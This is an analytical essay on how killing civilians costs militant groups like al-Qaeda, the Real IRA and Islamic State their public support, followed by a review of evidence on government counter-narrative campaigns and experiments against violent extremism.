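Clerics and former militants try to persuade a group's supporters that its attacks are wrong. When the group kills people its supporters care about, many of them reach that conclusion on their own. If leaders cancel an attack because they expect it to lose them supporters, they have been deterred. Al-Qaeda is the best group in which to look for this kind of deterrence, because American forces captured many of its leaders' private letters.

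### Zawahiri's letter to Zarqawi

Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a Jordanian, led al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, which beheaded hostages and bombed Shia civilians. In July 2005 Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote him a letter of complaint. Zawahiri called popular support the fighters' strongest weapon and warned that without it the movement would be "crushed in the shadows". According to *Zawahiri Letter Summary*, he cited the example of the Taliban, who had kept most Afghans out of government and whom the Afghan people did not defend in 2001. He wanted Zarqawi to consult Iraqis, stay on good terms with religious scholars, stop attacking the Shia and avoid excessive violence.

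Zawahiri mostly thought the violence was justified, but he objected to it because ordinary Muslims saw it on the news and did not understand the reasons for it. *Crushed in the Shadows* (Brahimi, 2010), a study of how the killing of Muslims damaged al-Qaeda's case, quotes his prediction that killing ordinary Shia would not be "acceptable to the Muslim populace", however Zarqawi explained it. Zawahiri was reasoning much like the leader in the earlier model, who weighs an attack against the supporters he will lose by it.

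*Al Qaeda Leader's Letter Questions Zarqawi Tactics* (Garamone, 2005) reports that American forces intercepted the letter before it reached Zarqawi. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2005), which oversees American intelligence agencies, published it that October. Zarqawi could have read it then, though his organisation called it a fake, and he attacked his own country a month later.

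### The Amman bombings

On 9 November 2005, Zarqawi's suicide bombers struck three hotels in Amman, Jordan, and killed about 60 people, many of them guests at a wedding. Thousands of Jordanians marched in protest, some shouting "Death to Zarqawi", and his family disowned him in newspaper advertisements.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, had surveyed Jordan that May and surveyed it again the next spring. The table gives its results for Jordanian Muslims, taken from Pew's *The Great Divide* (2006) and *Osama bin Laden Largely Discredited Among Muslim Publics in Recent Years* (2011), and from Horowitz (2009) and Time.

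| Survey | Confidence in bin Laden | Suicide bombing of civilians often or sometimes justified |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | – | 43% |
| 2003 | 56% | – |
| May 2005 | 61% | 57% |
| Spring 2006 | 24% | 29% |
| 2009 | 28% | – |
| 2011 | 13% | – |
| 2014 | – | 15% |

Between 2005 and 2006, support for suicide bombing fell by 28 percentage points in Jordan, but by only 11 in Pakistan and 5 in Indonesia, and it rose slightly in Turkey. The timing also suggests that the bombings caused Jordan's drop. In University of Jordan polls, 67% of Jordanians called al-Qaeda a legitimate resistance group in 2004, but only 20% did a month after the bombings, according to Ammon News' *Attacks changed view of terrorism* (2009).

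Schumann, Rottweiler and Gill (2022), in *Assessing the relationship between terrorist attacks against ingroup or outgroup members*, tested the connection using Pew's yearly figures for 2004 to 2011. They confirmed a sharp break after 2005 but found no correlation between support for terrorism and the attacks in Jordan. Their test could hardly have detected an Amman effect, because nearly all the casualties occurred in one year, and support fell that year and stayed down. Their measure of support, which includes people who think such violence is only rarely justified, was 56% just after the bombings. That is close to its eight-year average of 59%, so the deadliest year doesn't stand out. They think the small number of attacks in Jordan explains the result. Support dropped again between 2008 and 2009, when their data show no attacks in Jordan, so the Amman bombings can't have been the only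 influence.

A campaign had little to do with al-Qaeda's loss of support in Jordan after the 2005 Amman bombings. King Abdullah had already denounced terrorism and militant Islam, yet most Jordanians still approved of al-Qaeda, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Amman attack sours Jordanians on al Qaida*. Only eight days after the bombings, AsiaNews' *Support for Al-Qaeda dwindles among Jordanians in wake of attacks* (2005) reported that nearly two-thirds of the population had changed their minds. This supports Long and Wilner's view that al-Qaeda's metanarrative was vulnerable, though al-Qaeda itself did the damage. A government can publicise killings that people would otherwise not hear about or not believe, but Jordanians already knew about the Amman bombings.

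Jordanians also cared a good deal about who the victims were. The University of Jordan polled them again in June 2006, just after an American air strike had killed Zarqawi. According to *Terrorism Survey* (2006), a Jordanian blog post about the results, 93% called the Amman bombings terrorism, compared with 75% for attacks on civilians in Iraq by Zarqawi's organisation and 62% for the September 11 attacks. Only 54% called Zarqawi himself a terrorist, and 30% were unhappy to hear that he was dead. A group that wanted to keep Jordanians' sympathy therefore had a stronger reason to avoid bombing Amman than to avoid bombing New York.

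### Whether Zarqawi changed his targets

Nine days after the bombings, Zarqawi swore in a recording that he had not targeted Muslim civilians. In December a senior al-Qaeda leader named Atiyah rebuked him in a letter, published with the Combating Terrorism Center's *Letter Exposes New Leader in Al-Qa`ida High Command* (2006). Atiyah confirmed that Zawahiri's letter was genuine, ordered Zarqawi to consult bin Laden before declaring war on the Shia or expanding the war into neighbouring countries, and told him that sending messengers to al-Qaeda's leaders mattered more than "the recent operation of the hotels in Amman".

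Jordan had no second attack on the scale of the Amman bombings. The attack data that Schumann and colleagues used show 163 people killed or injured in Jordan in the year of the bombings, and only 12 over the next five years. But they show no casualties in the two years before the bombings either, when al-Qaeda was popular. Arrests may also have kept attacks rare. In mid-2004 King Abdullah claimed that the security services were catching a terrorist group every two weeks, according to Elcano Royal Institute's *Jordan* (2005). The lack of another large attack is weak evidence that anyone was deterred, because such attacks were already unusual in Jordan.

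The killing in Iraq continued. In February 2006 bombers destroyed the dome of the Askari shrine in Samarra, one of the holiest Shia sites, and American and Iraqi officials blamed Zarqawi's organisation. *Deadly Vanguards*, a 2009 study by Scott Helfstein, Nassir Abdullah and Muhammad al-Obaidi, counted the dead in attacks that al-Qaeda had claimed. Westerners made up 15% of the dead from 2004 to 2008, but only 2% from 2006 to 2008. If al-Qaeda's leaders wanted their followers to kill fewer Muslims and more Americans, they got the opposite. The study leaves out attacks that nobody claimed, so al-Qaeda could have made its record look better by not claiming some of its attacks.

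### Bin Laden's letters

American commandos took bin Laden's papers when they killed him in Abbottabad, Pakistan, in May 2011. A year later West Point's Combating Terrorism Center published 17 of them with a study, *Letters from Abbottabad*. Bin Laden had publicly complained about what Western powers and Arab rulers did to Muslims, but he privately worried about what other jihadists did to them. He urged the regional groups to give up attacks that killed Muslim civilians and concentrate on the United States. The American government chose which papers to release, and 17 is a very small sample, but they are consistent with what his deputies had written years before.

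*Letter Regarding Al Qaida Strategy* (Combating Terrorism Center, 2013) tells each branch to attack Americans and, if it can't find any, to look for them in neighbouring countries rather than attack other NATO members merely because they are easier to reach.

Bin Laden's colleagues also considered what to do about groups that disobeyed. Two of them warned the head of the Pakistani Taliban that they would take "public and firm legal steps" unless he corrected his mistakes, which included killing Muslim civilians, according to Tribal Analysis Center's *Abbottabad Letters Index*. Adam Gadahn, an American who made propaganda for al-Qaeda, went further in *Letter to Usama bin Ladin* (2011) and called for it to cut its ties with the Iraqi branch. Bin Laden publicly admitted in 2007 that fighters in Iraq had made mistakes, but he never disowned the branch. The Pakistani Taliban went on to kill more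 than 130 children at an army-run school in Peshawar in 2014.

The Combating Terrorism Center concludes that bin Laden seemed unable to control the regional groups, and Brahimi had thought the same before these letters became available. Communication was part of the problem. In letters seized in Iraq in 2008, a leader was still asking the Iraqi branch to answer complaints about its conduct and to send "the boring details" (Long War Journal, 2008). Bin Laden could send advice by courier, but the branches had their own money, weapons and fighters.

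Branch commanders also had less reason than bin Laden to worry about al-Qaeda's reputation. In the earlier numerical example, a group gave up an attack worth 20 because it expected to lose support worth 24. Suppose a branch gets the whole benefit of the attack, but two-thirds of the lost support would have gone to bin Laden and the other branches. The branch then loses only 8, so it attacks, even though al-Qaeda as a whole ends up worse off. Criticism that alarms al-Qaeda's leaders may therefore have no effect on the branch commander who chooses the targets.

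### Zawahiri's guidelines and an apology in Yemen

Zawahiri, who took over al-Qaeda after bin Laden's death, published general guidelines for jihad in September 2013. He told fighters not to bomb mosques, markets and gatherings where Muslims might be, and to leave other sects alone unless attacked. *Al-Qaeda Issues Strategic Guidelines for Jihadist Warfare* (Orton, 2015) explains that even if a sect attacked them, fighters were to strike only its leaders and those who had harmed Muslims, and to present the strike as defensive. Zawahiri also advised making peace with governments where possible, so that al-Qaeda could preach and build bases.

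Within days, gunmen from al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's Somali branch, killed 67 people in a shopping centre in Nairobi. They tried to let Muslims go, roughly as Zawahiri wanted. But in 2017 a truck bomb killed more than 500 people in Mogadishu, nearly all of them Muslims. Officials blamed al-Shabaab, which never claimed the attack. If al-Shabaab did it, fear of public anger apparently kept its leaders from claiming the attack but didn't stop them from sending truck bombs into a crowded city.

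The clearest response to public anger came from al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen. On 5 December 2013, the branch attacked the defence ministry compound in Sanaa and killed more than 50 people, many of them in the compound's hospital. It claimed responsibility, saying the compound was used to direct American drones. State television then broadcast security camera footage of a gunman in the hospital walking up to a group of unarmed people and throwing a grenade at them. Later that month the branch's military commander, Qasim al-Raymi, apologised. He said one fighter had disobeyed orders to stay out of the hospital, and he offered compensation to the victims' families.

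This is better evidence than Amman that publicity has an effect, because the branch was content to claim the attack until people saw the film. The government showed what the gunman had done, and because the branch already had a rule against it, the government did not have to argue about Islamic law or attack the branch's cause.

The evidence on its later targets is mixed. Raymi promised to continue the jihad, and in October 2014 the branch claimed a suicide bombing that killed more than 40 people at a gathering of the Houthis, a rebel movement drawn mainly from Yemen's Zaydi Shia minority. But when Islamic State killed more than 130 people in two Sanaa mosques in March 2015, the branch quickly denied responsibility and cited Zawahiri's guidelines. It may really have ruled out attacking mosques while still considering a Houthi rally a legitimate target. No one has shown that the apology caused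 this restraint, since the guidelines came before the hospital attack.

### The Real IRA after Omagh

The Real IRA, which broke away from the Provisional IRA in 1997 because it opposed the peace process, reacted much more quickly. On 15 August 1998 its car bomb killed 29 people, one of them pregnant with twins, in the Northern Irish town of Omagh. Members had telephoned warnings that gave the wrong location, so the police unknowingly moved people towards the bomb. Three days later the group apologised and suspended its operations, and in September it declared a complete ceasefire.

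The Real IRA's potential supporters had good reason to be angry about the Omagh bombing. Irish nationalists had voted heavily for the Good Friday peace agreement in May 1998, and the dead included Catholics and children. Sinn Féin, the Provisional IRA's political wing, condemned the bombing outright, which it had not done after the Provisionals' own bombings. The Real IRA was also small enough that its leaders could call a ceasefire that held for more than a year.

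The dissidents faced other pressures besides public revulsion. The British and Irish parliaments rushed through laws that made it easier to convict members of groups like theirs, and Provisional IRA men reportedly visited dissidents at home and told them to disband. The apology and first suspension came before the new laws, so revulsion probably explains those better than it explains the whole ceasefire.

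The Real IRA's ceasefire ended in early 2000. The group then bombed several targets in London, including BBC Television Centre, injuring some people but killing nobody. It never carried out another attack like Omagh, although the police also had informers and foiled some of its bombs. In 2009 its gunmen killed two British soldiers who were collecting pizzas at the gate of their barracks, and wounded the two delivery men. The group justified shooting the delivery men by saying that they were collaborating with the army by serving it, so eleven years after Omagh it was still willing to use the Provisionals' old argument about civilian contractors.

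### Islamic State's smaller audience

Zarqawi's successors lost many supporters. From 2006, Sunni tribes in western Iraq, which had sheltered al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch, turned against it and drove it out. Brahimi attributes the revolt ultimately to the branch's habit of declaring other Muslims unbelievers and killing them. The United States also paid the tribesmen and sent more troops, so disgust was not the only cause of the branch's defeat. The survivors did not become less violent. They assassinated tribal leaders, rebuilt during the war in Syria and took the name Islamic State.

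Al-Qaeda disowned Islamic State in February 2014. In its statement, al-Qaeda objected to the group's expansion into Syria against Zawahiri's orders, not to its treatment of civilians. Losing al-Qaeda's name did the group little harm. In June it captured Mosul and declared a caliphate, and by the end of 2015 about 30,000 foreigners had travelled to Syria and Iraq to fight, most of them for Islamic State.

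Nearly every prominent Muslim authority condemned Islamic State, and more than 120 scholars signed an open letter refuting its claims. Most Muslims also rejected it. Schumann and colleagues cite a 2014 poll in which only 3% to 5% of people in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates viewed it favourably. But in a population of ten million adults, 3% is 300,000 people, ten times the number of foreigners who went to fight. A group that wants a few recruits from each of many countries doesn't need majority support in any of them.

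Islamic State could also do without their money, because it taxed the millions of people it ruled, sold oil and took cash from captured banks. Its subjects could not safely withdraw their support, because it killed those who resisted. Its leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, controlled his fighters more firmly than bin Laden had ever controlled his branches, but he had little reason to restrain them.

In early 2015 Islamic State released a film of its men burning a captured Jordanian pilot to death. Jordanians were as furious as they had been after the Amman bombings, and their government stepped up its air strikes. Al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch had apologised when a government broadcast film of its gunman, but Islamic State made and distributed its own film. A government can't threaten to expose killings that a group is already advertising. Islamic State lost its territory between 2015 and 2019 because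 armies took it.

### When killing civilians wins support

Some audiences approve of attacks on civilians, and a group can then gain supporters by carrying them out. In 2004 the political scientist Mia Bloom argued that Palestinian groups had used suicide bombings to compete for followers, which she called outbidding. During the peace process of the 1990s most Palestinians opposed such attacks, and the groups that carried them out risked losing support. After the second uprising began in 2000, most Palestinians came to approve of them. Hamas and Islamic Jihad gained support by bombing, and secular rivals began to carry out suicide attacks too.

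The evidence for outbidding is disputed. Schumann and colleagues mention research finding that support for Hamas rose after its attacks on Israelis, and other work finding that Palestinian approval of violence predicted more attacks. But the sociologists Robert Brym and Bader Araj re-examined Bloom's case and did not find that competition explained the bombings. Both sides can be partly right, because an attack may make a group more popular even if its leaders ordered it for another reason, such as revenge.

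The same study of Jordan found that support for terrorism there was higher after years with more casualties in Israel. This is only suggestive, because the study had just eight yearly figures and many other events in the region may have affected opinion. But it fits the June 2006 poll, in which Jordanians judged attacks largely by who the victims were. Publicising the deaths of people the audience sees as enemies could therefore help the group that killed them.

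Competition between groups can also undermine restraint, even when most people disapprove of the violence. If a leader stops attacking targets that his most committed followers want to hit, a more violent rival may recruit those followers. Al-Qaeda faced this risk once Islamic State had become an alternative. Zawahiri kept to his guidelines anyway, which suggests that he still cared more about the wider public than about these followers, or thought he couldn't outdo Islamic State in brutality.

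### Learning from another group's mistakes

A leader is most likely to hold back from killing civilians when he depends on broad public support, the public objects to killing those particular victims, and his fighters obey him. Al-Qaeda's central leaders cared about a public that objected, but they could not make their branches obey. Islamic State's leader could control his fighters but did not need the public's support. One group in Algeria seems to have met all three conditions for a time, because it had watched another group destroy itself.

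In the 1990s the Armed Islamic Group declared every Algerian who had not joined it an unbeliever, and it massacred whole villages. Even its admirers abroad gave up on it. According to Brahimi, the militants in London who published its bulletin printed a fatwa against it in September 1997 and then closed the bulletin. In 1998 one of the Armed Islamic Group's commanders, Hassan Hattab, formed the Salafist Group for Preaching and Combat and promised to spare civilians. He needed villagers in the mountains east of Algiers for food and information, and he commanded his men directly. Bin Laden supported the new group, which for several years attacked mainly soldiers and police.

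Hattab learned this without anyone running a campaign to persuade him, and his restraint toward civilians did not make soldiers safer. The restraint also did not last. Hattab lost the leadership, the army wore the group down, and in 2007 the group became al-Qaeda's North African branch, which gave it an audience far beyond the Algerian villages. That December, its suicide bombers killed about 40 people in Algiers, including 17 United Nations staff. Its new leader, Abdelmalek Droukdal, insisted that any Muslim deaths in the war were mistakes. Al-Qaeda's commander in northern Iraq, an Algerian, called such bombings "sheer idiocy".

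## Government counter-narrative campaigns

Al-Qaeda lost much of its support in Jordan by bombing a wedding. Many governments pay for messages that might turn people against a violent group before it commits such an atrocity. A counter-narrative tries to discredit the story an extremist group tells about the world and its violence, such as a film in which a former fighter describes how Islamic State treated its own recruits. An alternative narrative promotes something else, such as religious tolerance or local politics, and may never mention the group.

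### Building a campaign

Planners begin by choosing an audience. People who search the internet for beheading videos are more likely than the general public to be potential recruits, but they are hard to find. Teenagers in a city are much easier to reach, though hardly any of them would ever join a violent group. Some campaigns instead address friends and relatives, who may be able to talk a person at risk out of joining.

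Campaign planners can criticize the group itself or particular things it does. They can argue from scripture, show victims or tell one person's story. They then need a messenger the audience will believe and a channel the audience already uses, such as radio in rural West Africa or Facebook in Iraq.

Before measuring anything, planners should have a theory of change, a step-by-step account of how watching a video will keep someone from joining or attacking, so that they know what to measure at each step. Treacy, Reed and Glazzard (2024), in *A systematic integrative review of counter-messaging communication campaigns*, looked for every public evaluation of a live campaign and found 30 reports on 25 campaigns. Only two campaigns used a theory of change, and only one of those stated what it was. For eight campaigns, the reports did not identify the intended audience.

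### Think Again Turn Away

The US State Department launched the English-language campaign Think Again Turn Away in late 2013. A small team at its Center for Strategic Counterterrorism Communications was already arguing online with militants' sympathisers in Arabic, Punjabi, Somali and Urdu. The same staff added English with no additional resources, according to South Carolina Public Radio. Carroll (2014) reported in *The State Department Is Fighting With ISIL on Twitter* that they used Twitter, Tumblr and YouTube to criticise Islamic State and al-Qaeda's branches. Alberto Fernandez, the official in charge, wanted to "contest the space" that the United States had left to its enemies, according to American Security Project's *US Countermeasure to IS Social Media Presence*.

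The US State Department's *DOT Performance Evaluation* (2015) found that the campaign's Twitter account gained only three followers in May 2015, although it had 21,726 followers and posted about nine times a day. The evaluation said that the account's growth had "almost completely stalled out" and that videos did not appeal to the team's target audiences. It counted followers, views, clicks, likes and shares, which don't show whether someone is a would-be fighter or a journalist.

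In 2016 the Obama administration turned the centre into the Global Engagement Center, which became better known for countering disinformation from foreign states. It shut in December 2024 after Congress let its mandate expire, and its remnants became an office for countering foreign information manipulation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed that office on 16 April 2025. He said it had censored Americans and cost more than $50 million a year, according to The Express Tribune (2025). KSL's *US State Department closing office aimed at countering foreign disinformation* reported that Democrats argued the closure would help Russia and China.

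The dispute over the Global Engagement Center was about Americans' free speech and other governments' propaganda, so its closure isn't evidence that messages against terrorism had failed. But researchers did lose a sponsor. According to RAND's *Evaluating Programs That Counter Violent Extremism*, the center had asked RAND to run randomised trials of such programmes, which few others had done.

### Say No to Terror

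In 2006 several Arab television channels broadcast an anti-terrorism advert in which a boy plays football in a crowded market and glass and debris fly past in slow motion. It reportedly cost $1 million. *Graphic TV ad against terrorism a mystery* (2006) reported that the Los Angeles company that made the advert said only that business people and activists who wished to stay anonymous had paid for it. The Washington Times (2006) identified the client as the Future Iraq Assembly, which described itself as an independent body of scholars, business people and activists but gave few other details.

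A similar campaign, Say No to Terror, appeared after American forces withdrew from Iraq and mostly addressed Saudis. It produced more than 20 short films, along with posters and a website, and ran adverts on Al-Arabiya and other pan-Arab channels. The adverts portrayed terrorists as criminals who killed Muslims and brainwashed children. The campaign's sponsor remains unknown.

Aly, Weimann-Saks and Weimann (2014), in *Making 'Noise' Online*, found that the campaign's themes followed the advice of earlier research, but judged that the campaign failed as "noise", meaning interference that keeps an audience from receiving the terrorists' message clearly. On YouTube, about 60% of commenters viewed the campaign negatively, and opponents posted more than 350 videos against it. Treacy and colleagues reported that the comments on Facebook were mostly positive. People who comment may not be typical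 of those who watch, so neither result shows what most Saudis thought.

### The Redirect Method

Google's sister company Jigsaw and the London firm Moonshot developed the Redirect Method for people already looking for extremist material. Analysts compile search terms that suggest sympathy for a group. When someone searches for one of these terms, an advert beside the results links to a playlist of existing videos that contradict the group. Many of the videos feature Muslim clerics or people who have left extremist groups. Vidhya Ramalingam, a co-founder of Moonshot, said that the work needed "content that's authentic and credible" more than huge investment, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Google aims to disrupt the Islamic State propaganda machine*.

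The main costs are setting up the campaign and buying adverts, so a sponsor can choose its budget. By 2022, Moonshot had used the method in more than 39 countries, according to *The Redirect Method* (Radicalisation Awareness Network, 2023).

In early 2016, an eight-week pilot against Islamic State reached 320,000 people, who watched more than half a million minutes of video, or about a minute and a half each, according to The Intercept (2016). YouTube later built the pilot's method into its search page. When the Counter Extremism Project, an advocacy group, tested YouTube's search over two days in April 2018, its researchers were three times as likely to find extremist videos as videos opposing them, according to CBS News' *YouTube's efforts to combat extremist videos falling short, researchers say*.

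RAND evaluated an American version of the method in 2018. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?* (2019), 3.2% of people who saw an advert after a jihadist search clicked on it, the same as for an average advertising campaign. The figure for far-right searches was 2.2%. Those who clicked watched for an average of 10 to 59 seconds, depending on the playlist. RAND's researchers could not tell whether the videos had changed anyone's beliefs or behaviour.

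One of the people behind the method told WNYC Studios that a small sample of viewers had engaged less with Islamic State material afterwards, but would not call the method a "silver bullet". This result at least measures behaviour, but the people who chose to click may already have been losing interest in the group.

### What the evaluations found

Treacy and colleagues reviewed 25 campaigns, of which 21 opposed Islamist extremism and 12 had funding from governments or the European Union. Most evaluators relied on social media metrics, usually together with an analysis of viewers' comments. None designed a study to measure what people did, so the best available evidence concerns attitudes.

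Only three studies directly measured attitudes to extremism or extremist groups. Two, one on American-funded radio programmes in Africa and the other on a radio drama in Burkina Faso, found no significant difference between listeners and non-listeners. The third, an experiment in the Middle East and North Africa, found that some attitudes improved and others worsened.

Both null results are open to doubt. In the study of American-funded radio, the comparison group may also have heard the programmes, which would hide any effect. The Burkina Faso study is much stronger, and is the only one of the 30 reports that Treacy and colleagues rated as high quality. *Fighting Violent Extremism With Narrative Intervention* (Bilali, 2022) tested the drama in 132 villages, where the treatment group met weekly for 12 weeks to listen. Bilali reports that these listeners became less likely to justify violence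 than people in the other villages. Whether this study counts as a null result therefore seems to depend on which survey questions one treats as measuring attitudes to extremism.

The third study fits poorly with the theory of delegitimization. People who saw its messages agreed with them more than the control group did, but this agreement was not significantly linked to their attitudes to extremism. People can evidently accept a criticism of a group without changing their minds about the group. Some campaigns may do harm. After a social media campaign in Indonesia, viewers gave significantly worse answers than the comparison group about living in separate communities and judging people by their appearance.

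The review also reports that audiences liked personal stories, and that two studies found people less receptive to messages challenging an ideology. This is discouraging for delegitimization, which consists largely of challenging ideologies, although people may dislike an argument and still remember it when making a decision.

Treacy and colleagues rated 21 of the 30 reports as low quality and eight as moderate. They thought the conclusions of 14 reports overstated or did not match the results. Their review included only work in English, and they suspect that most campaigns have no published evaluation.

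### Views, clicks and deterrence

A video's view count doesn't show whether it dissuaded the few viewers at risk of joining a violent group. Suppose a video reaches 100,000 people, 100 of whom would otherwise join such a group. If it changes the minds of ten of those 100, the campaign has achieved something valuable, but the view count would be the same if it had changed nobody's mind.

Likes and watch time have similar problems. A like may come from someone who already agreed with the video before watching it. An angry viewer may watch to the end to write a rebuttal, while a recruit who finds the argument convincing may stop after 20 seconds. The Redirect practitioner on WNYC also valued watch time because a viewer who spends three minutes on a counter-narrative is not spending them on Islamic State's videos. This reasoning holds only if the viewer would otherwise have been watching those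 videos, and he can still watch them afterwards.

A campaign may also reach many people but miss its intended audience. In December 2017 a Facebook campaign in Iraq received nearly 1.7 million views in 24 days. It targeted Sunnis, the group Islamic State recruited from, but according to Treacy and colleagues it reached Shia Muslims, whom Islamic State was killing. In eight of the reports they reviewed, most of them about a single American project, the viewers already opposed extremist violence or probably did. One team tested videos of Islamic State defectors on American college students.

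A campaign aimed at a broad audience will mostly reach people who already oppose terrorist violence, as most people in almost any country do. A group's opponents are also happy to watch and share criticism of it, while its supporters have reason to scroll past. Even the Redirect Method, which targets people by what they search for, cannot easily distinguish a sympathiser from a student writing an essay.

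### Open and hidden sponsors

Think Again Turn Away carried the State Department's name, so sceptics could dismiss it much as recruits dismiss government clerics. They could also reply with a list of American abuses, such as the one in MERIP (2015), which included the invasion of Iraq, torture and drone strikes.

In December 2015 six marketing experts who had reviewed the programme, some from Google and Twitter, questioned whether the government should run it at all. They especially doubted the value of messages under the State Department's seal, according to *Us isis propaganda online report* (2015), which recounts The Washington Post's reporting. Briggs and Feve similarly warn in *Review of Programs to Counter Narratives of Violent Extremism* that governments can be ineffective or even counterproductive messengers, because the people they most want to reach don't trust them.

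Hiding the sponsor avoids this only until viewers start to wonder who is paying. Sohail Raza of the Canadian Muslim Congress was convinced that the United States was behind the 2006 advert, and warned that this could breed mistrust among the would-be terrorists it targeted. Suspicion of a foreign government is enough to cause mistrust, and the secrecy adds to it by suggesting that the sponsor has something to hide. Aly and colleagues thought Say No to Terror might be unable to overcome this problem. In five of the studies that Treacy and colleagues reviewed, people expressed anger or mistrust towards a campaign's sponsor or channel.

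A government can try to get around this problem by supporting people the audience already trusts. Viewers generally found former extremists and their families authentic, though some thought the former extremists weak, stupid or not sorry enough. If the government hides its support and the audience finds out, an independent speaker starts to look hired. It therefore seems safer to disclose the funding and leave the speaker free to say what they want, including criticism of the government.

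Brookings' *Do counter-narratives actually reduce violent extremism?* argues that governments like counter-narratives partly because they keep attention on the extremists' behaviour and away from the governments' own. A recruit angry about torture by the police will notice that the campaign never mentions it.

### Whether the campaigns had a fair test

Defenders reply that most campaigns were too small, short and badly evaluated for anyone to conclude that they failed. Treacy and colleagues think continuing them may have merit, ideally alongside offline work. They want researchers to ask which kinds of campaign achieve which effects, more than whether campaigns work at all. Alastair Reed, one of the reviewers, also wants organisations to publish their failures. In *Do CVE counter-messaging campaigns work?*, he calls campaigns that show no effect "just as valuable" as successful ones.

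*The Impact of Counter-Narratives* (Amanullah, Silverman and colleagues, 2018) studied three campaigns and reports fresh evidence that social media "can help spark de-radicalisation". One of the three was ExitUSA, which encourages American white supremacists to leave their movement. According to Left Foot Forward, eight people contacted the organisation after watching its videos. That is a small number, but writing to ask about leaving is much more meaningful than watching a video. The researchers recognised that these people may already have been leaving the movement.

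Arithmetic supports the defenders' main point, because a campaign could prevent a tenth of recruitment and still appear useless in a large, well-run trial. Suppose researchers show 100,000 people the video from the earlier example, which persuades ten of every 100 potential recruits, and compare them with 100,000 people who haven't seen it. They should expect about 90 recruits in the first group and 100 in the second. Chance alone would often produce a gap that large, since the standard deviation of the difference is about $\sqrt{90 + 100} \approx 14$. The researchers would need roughly 15 times as many people to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

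That excuse is weaker for attitudes, because researchers can measure them in everyone they survey. If campaigns had large effects on attitudes, even rough studies would probably have found them more consistently. Not every campaign was small, either, since Say No to Terror ran television adverts across the Arab world. The existing studies are compatible with small benefits, no benefits or some harm, so it seems too early to stop asking whether these campaigns work.

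The evidence has improved little since the review. GPPi's *International trends in violent extremism prevention and evaluation* (2025), which draws on three surveys of experts, found little progress in evaluation between 2023 and 2025. Sommers and Nasrallah (April 2026) were still asking whether the field of preventing and countering violent extremism could do either.

The best recent trial of online messages measured behaviour, though it concerned ethnic hatred in Nigeria rather than terrorism. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic et al., 2026) reports an experiment on 73,136 users of X who had engaged with hateful posts. The researchers randomly chose about half of them as targets for an advert, a 42-second video of Nigerian celebrities that ran for 20 weeks. Fewer than half of the targeted users received it. Hateful posts in the targeted group fell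 by 2.5% compared with the control group, which implies a fall of about 5.5% among those who received the advert. About three-quarters of the effect persisted over the following four months.

The targeted users also posted 4.6% less overall, so the videos may have made them less active without making them less hateful. The effect was clearest among users who had posted relatively little hate before, and Jahani and colleagues found no significant change in the more hateful half. If campaigns against terrorism work in the same way, they will have the least influence on the most extreme people, who matter most.

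A campaign may still limit the influence of the most hateful users without changing their minds. The researchers also studied 400 accounts outside the experiment whose posts the participants had often shared. When more of an account's audience was in the targeted group, people both inside and outside that group shared fewer of its hateful posts. Extrapolating from this pattern, Jahani and colleagues estimate an average fall of about 53% in the sharing of these accounts' hateful posts. The trial did not test whether losing this support led these users to write fewer hateful posts.

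## What controlled experiments find about changing minds

Controlled experiments avoid the main weakness of most campaign evaluations because researchers choose at random who receives a message. But the participants are usually students or paid survey-takers, and hardly any of them would ever carry out an attack.

### Less prejudice, and little evidence about violence

Carthy, Doody and colleagues (2020), in *Counter-narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation*, gathered the experiments available by August 2018. They found 19 studies, 12 of them randomised. Most took place in North America and mainly involved university and high-school students. A 2025 plan for a newer review, *Government-Led Communication Campaigns for Reducing Violent Extremism*, found no other systematic review of counter-narratives.

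Because the studies used different questionnaires, Carthy and colleagues converted every result into standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread. In the 11 randomised trials with usable data, counter-narratives reduced risk factors for radicalisation by 0.38 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a counter-narrative had a lower risk score than about 65% of those who didn't, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. The seven studies without random assignment found almost no effect (0.05). On its CrimeSolutions website, the US Justice Department rates counter-narratives "Effective" and gives the effect as 0.23, which matches the lower end of the randomised trials' confidence interval rather than the 0.38 estimate.

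The risk factors were mostly forms of prejudice, such as hostility towards another group or seeing it as dangerous. Nearly half the studies tried to reduce them by showing admirable members of the disliked group, such as Muslims volunteering at Christmas or Poles who helped Jews during the Second World War. In randomised trials this technique reduced risk factors by 0.40 standard deviations, and giving people a different account of a conflict reduced them by 0.39. A film about kind Muslims may make Americans less hostile to Muslims without giving them any reason to reject an argument for killing Muslims. Most of this evidence therefore has little to do with delegitimization.

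Only one of the randomised trials tested what the review classes as persuasion. Students who disapproved of campus demonstrations read a story whose hero took the other side, and the story had no significant effect (0.08 in the wrong direction). One trial of inoculation, which warns people about a misleading message before they meet it, had the largest effect of any technique, at 0.57. Each of these figures comes from a single trial, and the differences between techniques were not statistically significant, so the figures are not a sound basis for ranking the techniques.

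In one trial, clips of helpful Muslims from films and television made viewers see Muslims as less of a threat, but also made them much more likely to say that most people look down on Muslims. The review counts the second result as a large increase in risk. That interpretation seems doubtful, because the question was about other people's prejudice, and viewers who warmed to Muslims may have become more aware of it.

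The review has three results on violence itself, and none shows a clear benefit. In one study, researchers asked Americans whether they supported military action in Muslim countries. In the other two, they asked people whether they agreed with far-right and Islamist propaganda. Carthy and colleagues classify these answers as intent to act violently, but none of the questions they describe is about whether the participant would personally hurt anyone. The experiments have hardly tested whether counter-narratives reduce violent intentions, so "no clear effect" mostly reflects a lack of evidence.

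### Warning people in advance

Inoculation, named by analogy with vaccination, exposes people to a weakened form of a manipulative argument, along with the answer to it, so that they will recognise the full-strength version later. *Active inoculation boosts attitudinal resistance against extremist persuasion techniques* tested an online game called Radicalise on 291 people. The game takes players through a recruiter's methods: finding someone vulnerable, gaining their trust, isolating them from their community and pressing them to commit a crime for the group. The researchers then tested how well players could judge whether invented WhatsApp messages were manipulative.

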